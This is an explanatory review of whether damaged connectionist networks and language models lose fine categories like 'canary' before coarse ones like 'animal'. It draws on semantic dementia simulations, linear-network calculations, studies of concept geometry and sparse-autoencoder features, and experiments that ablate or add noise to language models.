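2. They trained the network to complete an object from one part of it. Given a canary's visual features, for example, it had to produce the name and description.
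3. They removed a random share of the connections and tested the network again, repeating this 100 times at each of five severities.

The network's answer was the most active name unit if that unit's activation was above 0.5. Otherwise, the network was counted as giving no answer. With between 10% and 35% of connections removed, the network made roughly the same mix of errors as the patients. Missing answers increased, names of similar objects became more common and then less so, and names from the wrong domain hardly ever appeared.

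During training, objects with many features in common cause similar changes to the network's connections, so the hidden layer ends up with similar codes for them. Suppose these codes were positions on a line, with canary at 1, robin at 2 and hammer at 10, and the network gave whichever name was nearest. Damage that moved the canary's code up by 0.6 would change the answer to "robin". Only a move of more than 5 would change it to "hammer", and up to that point the network would still correctly classify the canary as living.

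The real network adds a second effect because it updates its activity repeatedly until it settles into a stable state. If damage removes the stripes from its representation of a zebra, the remaining features fit a horse, and the network may settle into the state for "horse". With more damage, the states for different animals merge into one that supports only what most animals have in common. The network can then still produce a general name but not a specific one.

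Coarse categories can outlast fine ones without any relearning, and the activation threshold for names doesn't fully explain why. To simulate sorting, the team chose the category label with the highest activation, with no threshold. The damaged network was still better at coarse sorting than fine.

Fruits provide the best evidence that similarity matters more than the level of a category. An apple is a living thing, but it looks more like a ball than like a cow. The network's codes for fruits were closer to those for man-made objects than to those for animals, so the team predicted that damage would harm the coarse distinction more than the finer one. Patients' results on the picture test confirmed this. The most severely affected patients sorted fruits as living or man-made at or below chance, but made almost no errors when separating fruits and vegetables from land animals and air creatures.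 The result for words was less clear, partly because few severely affected patients took that test.

Coarse categories usually, but not always, outlast fine ones, because members of different coarse categories usually have less in common than members of different fine categories. An experiment that compares levels of a taxonomy without measuring similarity can't separate the effect of level from the effect of similarity.

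### Different damage, different errors

The type of damage matters too. *Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things* (Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers, 2007) compared semantic dementia with herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that can destroy much the same part of the brain. Encephalitis often impairs knowledge of living things more than knowledge of man-made things, a pattern that is rare in semantic dementia.

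The team trained a similar network on 30 living and 30 man-made items and damaged the same connections in two ways. Removing connections weakened the signals through the hidden layer and impaired both domains about equally. Adding random noise to the connections kept the signals strong but sent them in wrong directions, which impaired animal naming more. Animals have more in common with each other than a car has with a boat, so a distorted signal for "fox" can easily lead to "dog".

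If similarity is the cause, the difference between the domains should disappear when all the items are close neighbours. The team tested this by asking seven patients with each disease for specific names, such as "kingfisher" instead of "bird" and "Rolls-Royce" instead of "car". The table gives the percentage of correct names.

| Patients | Animals, ordinary names | Man-made, ordinary names | Animals, specific names | Man-made, specific names |
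|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encephalitis | 72 | 93 | 28 | 34 |
| Semantic dementia | 48 | 44 | 26 | 27 |

The results matched the prediction. Both groups also showed some graded specificity, since they were much worse at specific names than at general ones. But among patients with similar overall accuracy, those with encephalitis more often gave the name of a similar thing, while those with dementia more often gave a general name or none. The network had also predicted this difference.

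Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, repeated the simulations with two sets of training items. One set reproduced the original result. With the other, which followed the 2004 procedure, removing connections harmed performance on man-made objects more than on animals. Adding noise still harmed performance on animals more, but the difference was much smaller. The two sets had almost the same structure, although the birds and mammals in the second were slightly less alike.

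Guest and colleagues conclude that the effect of each kind of damage depends on the statistics of the training items, so we can't simply equate one kind of damage with one disease. They also point out that removing a connection doesn't always weaken a signal, because some connections have negative weights that reduce activity.

The same caution should apply to language models. Categories may fail in a different order when units are zeroed than when noise is added, and a result for one set of categories may not hold for another.

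### Four animals and seven features

We can calculate what damage does in a linear network, a simpler kind of network with no thresholds, where each unit passes on a weighted sum of its inputs. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli used such a network in 2019 to explain the order in which children learn categories, and others have since applied it to semantic dementia.

Suppose a linear network with one hidden layer has to learn seven features of four animals:

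| Feature | Canary | Robin | Salmon | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bird | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| fish | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "canary" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "robin" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "salmon" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "trout" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition rewrites this table as a sum of modes. Each mode combines a pattern across the animals, such as the contrast between birds and fish, with the features that vary with that pattern. The singular value of a mode measures its strength.

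We can find the singular values by counting shared features. The canary shares three features with itself, two with the robin (animal and bird), and one each with the salmon and the trout (animal). For each mode, we add the counts for animals on the canary's side of the pattern, subtract those for animals on the other side, and take the square root.

| Mode | Calculation for the canary | Singular value |
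|---|---|---|
| All four animals | √(3 + 2 + 1 + 1) = √7 | 2.65 |
| Birds against fish | √(3 + 2 − 1 − 1) = √3 | 1.73 |
| Canary against robin | √(3 − 2) = √1 | 1 |
| Salmon against trout | the same, starting from the salmon | 1 |

The coarse modes are stronger because more animals share their features. How much stronger they are depends on the data. If each animal had ten features of its own instead of one, the singular values would be 4, 3.46, 3.16 and 3.16. The modes would stay in the same order but be nearly equal in strength.

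Stronger modes are also learned first. If training starts from very small weights, each mode grows according to

*rate of growth = 2 × current strength × (singular value − current strength)*

While a mode's strength is close to zero, its growth rate is roughly proportional to its singular value. If every mode starts at 0.001, the animal mode reaches half its final strength after 1.5 units of training time, the bird-fish mode after 2.2, and the two individual modes after 3.5. The network therefore learns what all animals have in common before it can tell birds from fish, and learns the names last.

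### Deleting units, with and without retraining

A linear network's output is the sum of its hidden units' contributions. If we delete each hidden unit with probability one half, each output falls by half on average. The singular values fall to 1.32, 0.87, 0.5 and 0.5, so coarse and fine modes lose the same share of their strength.

Retraining changes this, because a layer of *k* hidden units can carry at most *k* independent modes, and total error is smallest when the network keeps the *k* strongest. With enough retraining, a network with two units left will keep the animal mode and the mode that separates birds from fish. With one unit left, it will keep only the animal mode.

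The table shows the outputs for a canary. The second row is an average over many random deletions.

| Network | animal | bird | fish | "canary" | "robin" | "salmon" | "trout" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the units deleted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrained with two units | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrained with one unit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

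Without retraining, the network's confidence falls for every answer, but "canary" is still its highest-scoring name. Retraining produces graded specificity. With two units, the retrained network classifies the canary as a bird with full confidence but can't distinguish a canary from a robin. With one unit, it classifies the canary only as an animal.

In *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia*, Jarvis, Klar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with a larger linear network and a hierarchy of at least four levels. They deleted hidden units in steps until none remained, in one version with 200 epochs of retraining after each step and in another with no retraining. They also tried hidden units with ReLU, a simple non-linearity that sets negative values to zero. The errors below are percentages relative to an untrained network.

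| Hidden units | Retraining | Error at level 1 (coarsest) | Error at level 4 (finest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 58.25 | 79.88 |
| Linear | 200 epochs | 0.0 | 62.50 |
| ReLU | None | 51.50 | 84.50 |
| ReLU | 200 epochs | 2.75 | 62.50 |

The paper doesn't define the levels, but it states that retraining protects general features, so level 1 must be the coarsest. It also doesn't specify how many units were missing when the errors were measured.

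Jarvis and colleagues conclude that relearning is necessary for the human pattern when a network's output is linear. Without it, they write, knowledge disappears at all levels at once. But in their own results, even without relearning, the error was 22 points higher at the finest level than at the coarsest with linear units, and 33 points higher with ReLU. Relearning widened these gaps to about 60 points, so it strengthened the pattern but did not create all of it.

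The four-animal network suggests one reason for the smaller gap. Deleting random units weakens every mode by the same share on average, but in any single network it also makes the modes leak into one another. The leak between two modes is a random number times the square root of the product of their strengths. The animal mode has strength 2.65 and the canary-against-robin mode has strength 1, so the leak between them is √(2.65 × 1) = 1.63 times the random number. As a share of each mode's own strength, that is 1.63 times the random number for the weaker mode but only 0.61 times for the stronger one, so the leak does more relative harm to the fine distinction. Whether this explains the gap in the larger network is untested.

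Relearning can also explain why patients fall back on familiar examples. In the experiment, when some objects appeared twice as often as others during retraining, the network began to misidentify the rarer objects as the more frequent ones. If a network can no longer distinguish canaries from robins and is retrained on robins twice as often, its average error is smallest when it outputs two-thirds "robin" and one-third "canary" for both birds.

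The 2004 network showed the human pattern without any relearning, but this doesn't contradict the newer result. The older network had non-linear outputs and settled into stable states, and its tests recorded which answer was most active. Jarvis and colleagues instead measured how far each output was from its correct value. If "canary" falls from 1 to 0.6 while "robin" rises from 0 to 0.4, the output error is large, but "canary" is still the most active name and above the threshold of 0.5, so the answer counts as correct. The apparent size of the gradient therefore depends partly on what the experiment measures.

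It's also uncertain whether relearning causes the pattern in patients. Relearning is well established after sudden injuries such as strokes, but Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for it in semantic dementia is limited. They also retrained the network on all the original objects and features after every loss, which is more systematic than a patient's daily experience.

### A prediction for language models

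If language models behave like these toy networks, ablating a frozen model should produce a smaller gap between coarse and fine categories than pruning the same units and retraining. Retraining lets a model move its coarse distinctions into the remaining units, which a frozen model can't do, and models are known to relearn removed concepts. This inference comes from networks trained on a few dozen objects at most, or on simple artificial hierarchies, and language models differ from them in almost every other way.

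The prediction is about the size of the gradient, because a frozen model could also have one. It could confuse canaries with robins before it confuses animals with tools, since similar codes make fine distinctions fragile even without retraining. A gradient in a frozen model would therefore not show that the model had reorganised in a way that preserves coarse categories.

A fair test would be to remove the same units from two copies of a model, retrain one, and ask both the same coarse and fine questions. Retraining usually improves overall performance, so the researcher would have to prune the retrained copy further until the two had similar total scores. Otherwise, the comparison would mix the effect of retraining with the effect of milder damage. The pruning might have to be severe, because retraining can restore everything in the four-animal network as long as four hidden units remain,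 however many there were at the start.

If the retraining text mentions animals far more often than canaries, the coarse category may also recover better simply because the model gets more practice with it. A researcher could compare ordinary text with text that mentions coarse and fine categories equally often. If coarse categories recovered better only with ordinary text, unequal practice would be the likelier explanation. If they did so with both, that would be better evidence that a model with less capacity retains the distinctions that more things share.

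## How do language models represent coarse and fine categories?

The toy networks lost fine categories first largely because their representations of a canary and a robin were similar. Language models seem to represent coarse and fine distinctions along mostly separate directions. If so, ablating the right direction could remove either kind of distinction and leave the other intact. Damage spread over every direction should erase smaller differences first, but there is little evidence that the fine differences are the smaller ones in language models.

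Even small language models can correctly answer many questions about category membership. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models on 16,903 questions, such as whether a koala is a type of animal, in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026). The models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, had F1 scores of 78.5 and 88.5 out of 100, compared with 46.7 for always giving the more common answer.

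The team then connected the models to a network that turns pictures into vectors, and trained only the connection, using specific names such as "sparrow" but no category names. The combined models could still recognise that a sparrow was a bird more often than chance. They could not do this when the team paired names with pictures at random, but they could when it shuffled names only within a category. The coarse category therefore seems to depend on its members looking alike.

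### A category as its parent plus a difference

The best-known account of how language models represent such hierarchies is by Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They studied the output vectors that a model multiplies with its final residual stream to get each token's logit. From the output vectors of Google's Gemma, they estimated a vector for each of 957 concepts. They took these concepts from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words into broader and narrower categories. The final version of the paper adds Llama 3.

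Their starting point is that moving along a concept's direction should change the probability of that concept and nothing else. Making a text more about birds and less about fish, for example, should not change how likely it is to be about an animal. It follows that the vector for "bird" contains the whole vector for "animal", plus a difference at right angles to it:

*bird = animal + difference, where animal · difference = 0*

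If the vector for "animal" is (2, 0) and the vector for "bird" is (2, 1), their difference is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to "animal". By the same reasoning, the difference between plants and animals is perpendicular to the difference between birds and mammals. The team's conference slides report angles close to this prediction in Gemma 2B.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that the same geometry appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. One reason could be how researchers fit the vectors. Gemma 2B's output vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so for almost any small group of words, some vector has the same inner product with every member. The average of any subgroup then has that inner product with it too. If the group's vector is scaled suitably, subtracting it from the subgroup's average leaves a difference at right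 angles to it. A made-up category of "canary", "invoice" and "Tuesday" could therefore pass the test. Running the test on many such categories would show how much of the pattern comes from the fitting.

Another explanation, from Nava and Wyart's *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), is that the geometry comes from which words appear near each other in text. Words that are closer in WordNet tend to occur together more often, so "tree" occurs with "plant" more often than with "organism". Nava and Wyart fitted a curve to this tendency and calculated the vectors that word2vec, an older method for turning words into vectors, should learn from it.

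The calculation predicts that the directions along which the vectors vary most separate coarse categories before fine ones. In a small tree of organisms, every word has roughly the same value along the first direction, the second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart found this order in word2vec and in Gemma 2B's output vectors. Across many trees sampled from WordNet, both sets of vectors matched the prediction much better than with shuffled labels.

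They also ran the right-angle test on vectors calculated from the curve alone and got a result close to Gemma's. So the right angles are not evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. The right angles disappeared when each category was given the wrong parent. But this control doesn't rule out the fitting problem, because a category's words don't belong to the wrong parent's group.

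### Categories in the middle layers

Output vectors don't show how a model represents a category while it processes a text, so Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied the middle layers in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They also included names made of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". They tested four models on hierarchies of places, research topics, people, organisations and organisms, using only relations that the model got right in a multiple-choice test.

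For each domain and level, they fitted a linear map from a child's vector to its parent's, such as from Osaka to Japan. Running the map in reverse gave each parent a concept vector, which points towards where its children should be. The team used these vectors in two tests:

- **Accuracy** is how often a child's vector has its largest product with the right parent's concept vector.
- **Causal success** is how often swapping concept vectors changes the model's preference. For "Paris is part of", the team subtracted the vector for France and added the one for Germany, then checked whether "Germany" had become more likely than "France".

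The team tested the maps on branches it had not used to fit them. For places, for example, it fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa. Each cell gives accuracy, then causal success.

| Model | Places | Topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
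| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

The parent category could therefore usually be recovered from the child's vector, but changing the recoverable part of the vector often didn't change the model's answer. This gap was largest for organisms in Qwen3 14B. Sakata and colleagues suggest that this model may use a non-linear representation to make its predictions.

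The study does not measure whether the levels are at right angles. Its maps worked best with 150 to 250 of the 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions in the residual stream, so removing one direction would probably leave much of the category information behind. Maps fitted on one domain often had little causal effect in another, even where they could still identify the right parent. Ablating the hierarchy of places might therefore spare the hierarchy of organisms, although the team did not run this ablation.

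Some errors also suggest that the levels are partly independent. From Llama 3.1 8B's vectors, the maps put the Chinese city of Leping in India but got its wider region and continent right. They correctly identified the dolphin as a cetacean but grouped cetaceans with fish. Both errors came from reading an undamaged model, so they don't show how knowledge fails under ablation.

### Reversing "is a kind of"

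A model also has to represent which of two categories contains the other. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) gave models sentences such as "The word A relates to B". They trained probes to distinguish hypernymy, the step from a specific word to a more general one (dog to animal), from hyponymy, the step in the opposite direction (dog to beagle). The probes also had to recognise synonyms, opposites and unrelated words. They then swapped A and B, which turns every hypernymy pair into a hyponymy pair and vice versa.

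| Model | Hypernymy pairs, original → reversed | Hyponymy pairs, original → reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.67 → 0.43 |
| GPT-2 | 0.71 → 0.63 | 0.74 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 → 0.81 | 0.89 → 0.65 |

When the word pairs were reversed, the probe's accuracy fell by 0.07 to 0.09 on hypernymy pairs and by 0.24 to 0.29 on hyponymy pairs. Diera and Scherp conclude that the models represent hypernymy more robustly. But the right label for a reversed hyponymy pair is hypernymy, so the larger drop means the probe often failed to recognise hypernymy in these pairs. A probe that favoured the label "hyponymy" would give the same result. The paper also gives conflicting examples of which word order counts as hypernymy, so it isn't clear which direction the models handle better.

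In Llama 3.1 8B, Diera and Scherp also zeroed the 256 sparse-autoencoder features that the probe relied on most for each relation. This reduced the probe's margin in favour of the right relation by 0.18 standard deviations for hypernymy and 0.94 for hyponymy. Zeroing random features had less than a tenth of the effect. Diera and Scherp conclude that the model represents hypernymy with many redundant features and hyponymy with a compact set.

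After damage, the probe's answer changed from right to wrong at similar rates for the two relations, 35% and 41%. This gives little sign that the step from "canary" to "animal" is redundant, which might have helped it survive damage. The team measured effects only on the probe, so we don't know whether the model's own answers would change.

### Why an "animal" feature can miss dogs

Ablating sparse autoencoder features is an attractive way to remove one level of a hierarchy, because an autoencoder may have one feature for animals and another for dogs. But the features don't always match the categories people expect.

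One problem is feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaces a broad feature with several specific ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature for punctuation that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. If a feature for "animal" splits this way, researchers can't remove the general category by ablating a single feature.

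Feature absorption is harder to notice, because a general feature still exists but has gaps. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trace it to the penalty that makes autoencoders use few features at once. Suppose a text about a dog contains one unit of an "animal" direction and one unit of a "dog" direction at right angles to it. The autoencoder can reproduce this vector in two ways:

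- With an "animal" feature and a "dog" feature, each at strength 1, the total strength is 2.
- With one feature that points along *animal + dog*, the total strength is √2, or about 1.41.

Both reproduce the vector exactly, but the second has a smaller penalty. The autoencoder therefore learns a "dog" feature that includes "animal", and an "animal" feature that is active for other animals but not for dogs.

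In a small simulation, Chanin and colleagues confirmed that hierarchy causes absorption. The autoencoder recovered all four artificial features when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the more specific feature absorbed the more general one.

They then studied which features in Gemma 2 2B represent a word's first letter. One feature was active for most words beginning with S, but not for "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature was only slightly aligned with a probe for S, but it was so strongly active that it contributed about as much along the probe's direction as the general feature usually did. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When they removed the part of this feature that lay along the probe's direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

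Absorption occurred in every autoencoder the team tested, including hundreds trained by others, and was more common in larger and sparser ones. The tests only involved first letters, but the same cause should affect categories such as "animal" and "dog", because every dog is an animal. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives a geographic example, in which a feature for Asia might exclude India.

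Absorption could badly distort an experiment that tests whether fine categories fail before coarse ones. The "animal" feature would be inactive on a text about dogs, so ablating it would subtract nothing and the coarse category would seem to survive. Ablating the "dog" feature would remove both categories for dogs, so they would seem to fail together. It would be better to measure how much each active feature contributes along a probe's "animal" direction and remove all of those contributions.

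### Removing one level at a time

Suppose a model represents each thing by its position on three perpendicular axes. The first separates animals (+2) from tools (−2), the second birds (+1) from fish (−1), and the third canaries (+0.5) from robins (−0.5).

| | Canary | Robin |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | (2, 1, 0.5) | (2, 1, −0.5) |
| After projecting out the third axis | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
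| After projecting out the first axis | (0, 1, 0.5) | (0, 1, −0.5) |

After the third axis is projected out, the model no longer distinguishes a canary from a robin, but it still classifies both as birds and animals. Projecting out the first axis removes the distinction between animals and tools but preserves the one between a canary and a robin. The second result is the reverse of graded specificity, and together the two ablations form a double dissociation between the coarse and fine levels.

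The result depends on removing an axis instead of a concept's whole vector. In Park and colleagues' geometry, the vector for "bird" is (2, 1, 0), because it includes the vector for "animal". Projecting it out changes the canary to (0, 0, 0.5), which removes "animal" along with "bird". It also changes a fish at (2, −1, 0) to (0.8, −1.6, 0), so the fish becomes less clearly an animal. Removing only the finer level requires projecting out the difference between "bird" and "animal", which is the second axis.

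### Damaging every level at once

If the damage instead adds random noise to all three axes, and the model's classification on each axis depends on whether the number is positive or negative, an error occurs when the noise changes the sign. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise must be at least four standard deviations to change the classification from animal to tool, two to change it from bird to fish, and one to change it from canary to robin. The table shows the error rates, assuming the noise follows a bell curve.

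| Standard deviation of the noise | Animal or tool | Bird or fish | Canary or robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 40.1% |

This pattern is graded specificity. The gap between the three levels' error rates is widest when the noise is moderate. Very strong noise closes the gap by bringing all three rates close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

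Untargeted damage has this effect only if it changes the numbers by similar amounts on every axis. Halving every number changes no signs, so on its own it causes no errors. Removing one axis at random is equally likely to destroy any of the three distinctions. Ablating many random units might produce similar changes on every axis if each unit contributes a little to all of them, but that depends on the model.

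The same model can therefore show graded specificity, its reverse, or neither, depending on how a researcher damages it. Researchers can learn little about the order in which categories fail from an ablation chosen to target canaries, because the choice of target determines which level is lost. Diffuse damage is a better test, but the coarse level survives it better in this example only because the coarse difference is four times as large as the finest one.

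### Are the coarse differences larger?

Whether an error occurs depends on how far apart the two sides of a category split are for each word. A coarse direction can be stronger than a fine one simply because it separates more words, as in the four-animal network. So although the order in which Nava and Wyart found the categories reflects a stronger direction between plants and animals than between birds and fish, plants and animals may not be further apart for each word.

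We can calculate both from the curve they fitted to word co-occurrence, using their tree of seven words (organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish). The last column shows how often noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would change the sign for a word at the typical distance.

| Distinction | Strength of the direction | Words it separates | Typical distance from the midpoint | Error rate |
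|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant or animal | 2.71 | 6 | 0.67 | 9.0% |
| Bird or fish | 1.80 | 2 | 0.95 | 2.9% |

The coarse direction is stronger in total, but each word is closer to the midpoint, so the coarse distinction would fail first. This assumes that the model makes each distinction along a single direction. If it output the nearest word instead, the coarse distinction would be slightly more robust, because "bird" is 1.90 from "fish" and 1.98 from "flower". But the tree has two plants that "bird" could be mistaken for and only one fish, so coarse errors could still be at least as common.

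These figures come from a fitted curve, and Gemma's own vectors match the theory only approximately. The figures also describe output vectors, and the middle layers could be different. Sakata and colleagues plotted the concept vectors of Llama 3.1 8B and found that places formed clusters such as Africa and Asia, which might mean the coarse differences are large in the middle layers. But the plots show the directions with the most total variation, so they have the same problem as the strengths in the table.

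A direct test would measure the distance between sibling categories at each level in a model's middle layers, and how far a given kind of damage moves the vectors along the directions that separate those categories. The ratio of the two would predict which level fails first. None of these studies makes that comparison, so finding out whether a language model loses "canary" before "animal" still requires damaging a model and testing it at both levels.

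## Do coarse categories outlast fine ones in damaged language models?

Nobody knows yet because, as far as we can tell, no published study has damaged a large language model at several severities and compared its answers at more than one level of a taxonomy.

Experiments with other aims offer some indirect evidence. When researchers add noise to a model that names pictures, it often gives a related word before it produces nonsense, which fits graded specificity. But zeroing a few well-chosen neurons can destroy all of a model's output at once, and then we can't see which categories fail first. Coarse categories can easily look more robust than they are, so we need to know what a fair test would control for before we can weigh these results.

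### What a fair test must control

Guessing favours questions with fewer options. Suppose damage destroys 40% of a model's answers at both levels, and the model guesses whenever it has lost the answer. On a coarse question with two options, such as animal or tool, half the guesses are right, so the score is 60 + 20 = 80%. On a fine question with ten options, a tenth of the guesses are right, so the score is 60 + 4 = 64%. The coarse category seems to have survived better, although the model lost the same amount of knowledge at both levels. The standard correction is

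*corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)*

This gives (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.60 for the coarse questions and (0.64 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90 = 0.60 for the fine ones.

The correction is valid only if a model without the answer picks evenly among the options. If the ten options are five birds and five tools, a model that can no longer tell canaries from other birds but can still tell birds from tools will pick among the birds and be right 20% of the time instead of 10%. Its fine score then includes some credit for the coarse distinction. It's safer to use only birds as options for the fine question, and to give every question the same number of options.

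Free naming has a different problem, because every correct name is also correct at the coarse level. The coarse score can therefore never be lower than the fine one, whatever the damage. Suppose a model names 60 of 100 pictures correctly, where 50 show different animals and 50 show different tools. If it picks its 40 wrong names at random from the other 99 names, about half of them (49 in 99) will be in the right category, for a coarse score of about 80%. The evidence for graded specificity therefore depends on how far the number of wrong names in the right category exceeds 20.

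The chance rate also depends on which words the damaged model tends to produce. A model that answers "dog" to every picture gets the coarse category of every animal right. To correct for this, a researcher can shuffle the wrong answers among the pictures the model got wrong and count how many still match the category. Shuffling doesn't change the count for the "dog" model, so its category matches are no better than chance.

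Word frequency matters because damage can push a model towards common responses. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) removed experts from mixture-of-experts models. One of them, Nemotron, answered 14.0% of non-English requests in the wrong language when intact, and 25.4% after 50% pruning. Most of these answers were in English. If a damaged model outputs "animal" instead of "canary", the reason may simply be that "animal" is the more common word. Longer answers are also more likely to fail. If each token has a 10% chance of going wrong, a one-token answer is correct 90% of the time and a three-token answer 73%. Pairs such as "dog" and "mammal" make useful controls because the finer category has the more common name.

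Finally, the intact model has to answer questions correctly at both levels. In *H-Probes* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered only 2 of 83 questions about the lowest level of a hierarchy correctly before any ablation and none afterwards, a drop too small to interpret. On 82 questions about common ancestors, accuracy was 40.24% both before and after the ablation of directions linked to hierarchy, but many individual answers changed. The model kept 17 of its 33 correct answers and gained 16 new ones, while after a random ablation it kept 24 and gained 11. A test should therefore record which answers change, as well as the total correct.

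Low scores on intact models are a common obstacle. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) found that open models answered questions about taxonomies poorly, although linear probes on their activations identified the categories much more accurately than the models' answers did. Qwen2.5-7B's concept vectors had the right-angle geometry that Park and colleagues described, but this did not guarantee consistent answers across levels.

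### Near misses in picture naming

The most relevant evidence about severity comes from *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026). The team damaged LLaVA 1.6, the model also used in the BLUM study. When intact, the model correctly named 158 of 175 pictures from a clinical naming test. The team used only those 158, so the damaged model's errors don't include pictures the intact model had already misnamed.

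In each run, the team chose one of the 40 layers and a random 10% to 100% of its 5,120 dimensions. They added noise to every weight attached to those dimensions, using the BLUM study's formula. Ten noise levels and 50 random draws for each setting gave 200,000 runs. Another model classified each answer as correct or as one of six kinds of error.

The team measured severity as the noise level times the share of dimensions. Accuracy fell steadily, from 96.5% at the lowest severity to 50% at 0.73 and 0.6% at the highest, 2.0. At moderate severity, related words appeared, such as "corn" for peas. From a severity of 1.21 upward, nonwords such as "sassd" for a tractor outnumbered correct answers.

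This order fits graded specificity, but the scoring can't confirm it. A semantic error is any real word related to the target in meaning but not in sound, such as "moth" for a butterfly. "Insect" would count the same way, although it would show that the model had kept the coarse category and lost the fine one. A related word that also sounds similar, such as "dragonfly", is scored separately. Unrelated words also form a single group, so errors that confuse living things with man-made ones aren't distinguished from those that don't.

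The results at high severity are also unclear. The paper states in one place that failures to respond dominate under the heaviest damage, and in another that they peak earlier and then give way to nonwords. Either way, these errors differ from those of patients with semantic dementia, who often give general names. But the scoring counts descriptions as failures to respond, so it could have hidden answers such as "some kind of bird".

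The team could use the same 200,000 runs to test whether wrong names stay in the right category more often than chance, and whether that advantage disappears as damage increases. They would need to place every real-word answer in a taxonomy, separate "moth" from "insect", and compare the results with shuffled answers at each level of damage.

Accuracy depended strongly on which layer was damaged, averaging 20.2% for the first layer and 71.9% for the last. Damage to the last ten layers gradually shifted responses from correct answers to related words and then to nonwords, while damage to the first ten quickly led to nonwords or no answer. Semantic errors came mainly from damage to layers 17 to 29. In the BLUM study, these errors peaked in earlier layers, and the first few layers were unusually robust. These differences may have arisen because Yang and colleagues altered all the weights attached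 to a dimension, including one used in the rescaling step, whereas the BLUM study altered a share of the layer's weights.

The paper's headline result is less relevant here. For 97.8% of 278 people with aphasia after a stroke, at least one run of the model gave numbers of answers similar to the patient's in at least six of the seven answer categories. But the team chose the best of 200,000 runs for each person. The figure was 55.8% when they used the median result over the 50 random draws for the chosen setting. In a stricter comparison, five randomly chosen settings included a match for 34.9% of patients, compared with 25.8% for invented profiles that drew the number of answers in each category independently. The model's errors therefore occur in somewhat human-like combinations, but none of these patients was selected for semantic dementia.

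### What remains after a feature module is removed

After a concept's features are ablated, a model can still give answers of the right kind, even though they are wrong. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* identified modules, groups of sparse-autoencoder features that are active together across layers. The team took the five most active features at each token in Gemma 2 2B and linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations had a correlation above 0.9. They then discarded features active on more than 1% of ordinary text.

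Each question combined a thing, such as China, with a relation, such as "capital city of". The table lists the most likely next tokens after the team ablated the module for either the thing or the relation.

| Question | Intact model | Thing ablated | Relation ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of China | Beijing 97% | Madrid 39%, Warsaw 10%, Rome 9.5% | the 12%, China 6.7%, Beijing 6.4% |
| Capital of Nigeria | Abuja 85% | New 7.7%, Islamabad 7.3%, Kathmandu 6.0% | Lagos 17%, the 12%, Nigeria 7.1% |
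| First letter of "break" | B 62%, b 17% | T 40%, C 11%, A 10% | K 30%, E 14%, k 13% |

Without its China module, the model still named a capital. Without the module for "first letter", it still gave a single letter, and for "break" its most likely answers were other letters in the word. The model seems to have lost the precise instruction and kept a vaguer one, to give some letter of the word. The result for "like" fits this explanation less well, because the most likely answer was "A", which is not in the word.

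This is weak evidence that the coarse category survived inside the model, because the prompt supplied that category. The question about China followed three examples, including "The capital city of Peru is Lima". A model with no information about China could still answer with a capital by following the pattern in these examples. Examples with single letters as answers would likewise make another single letter more likely.

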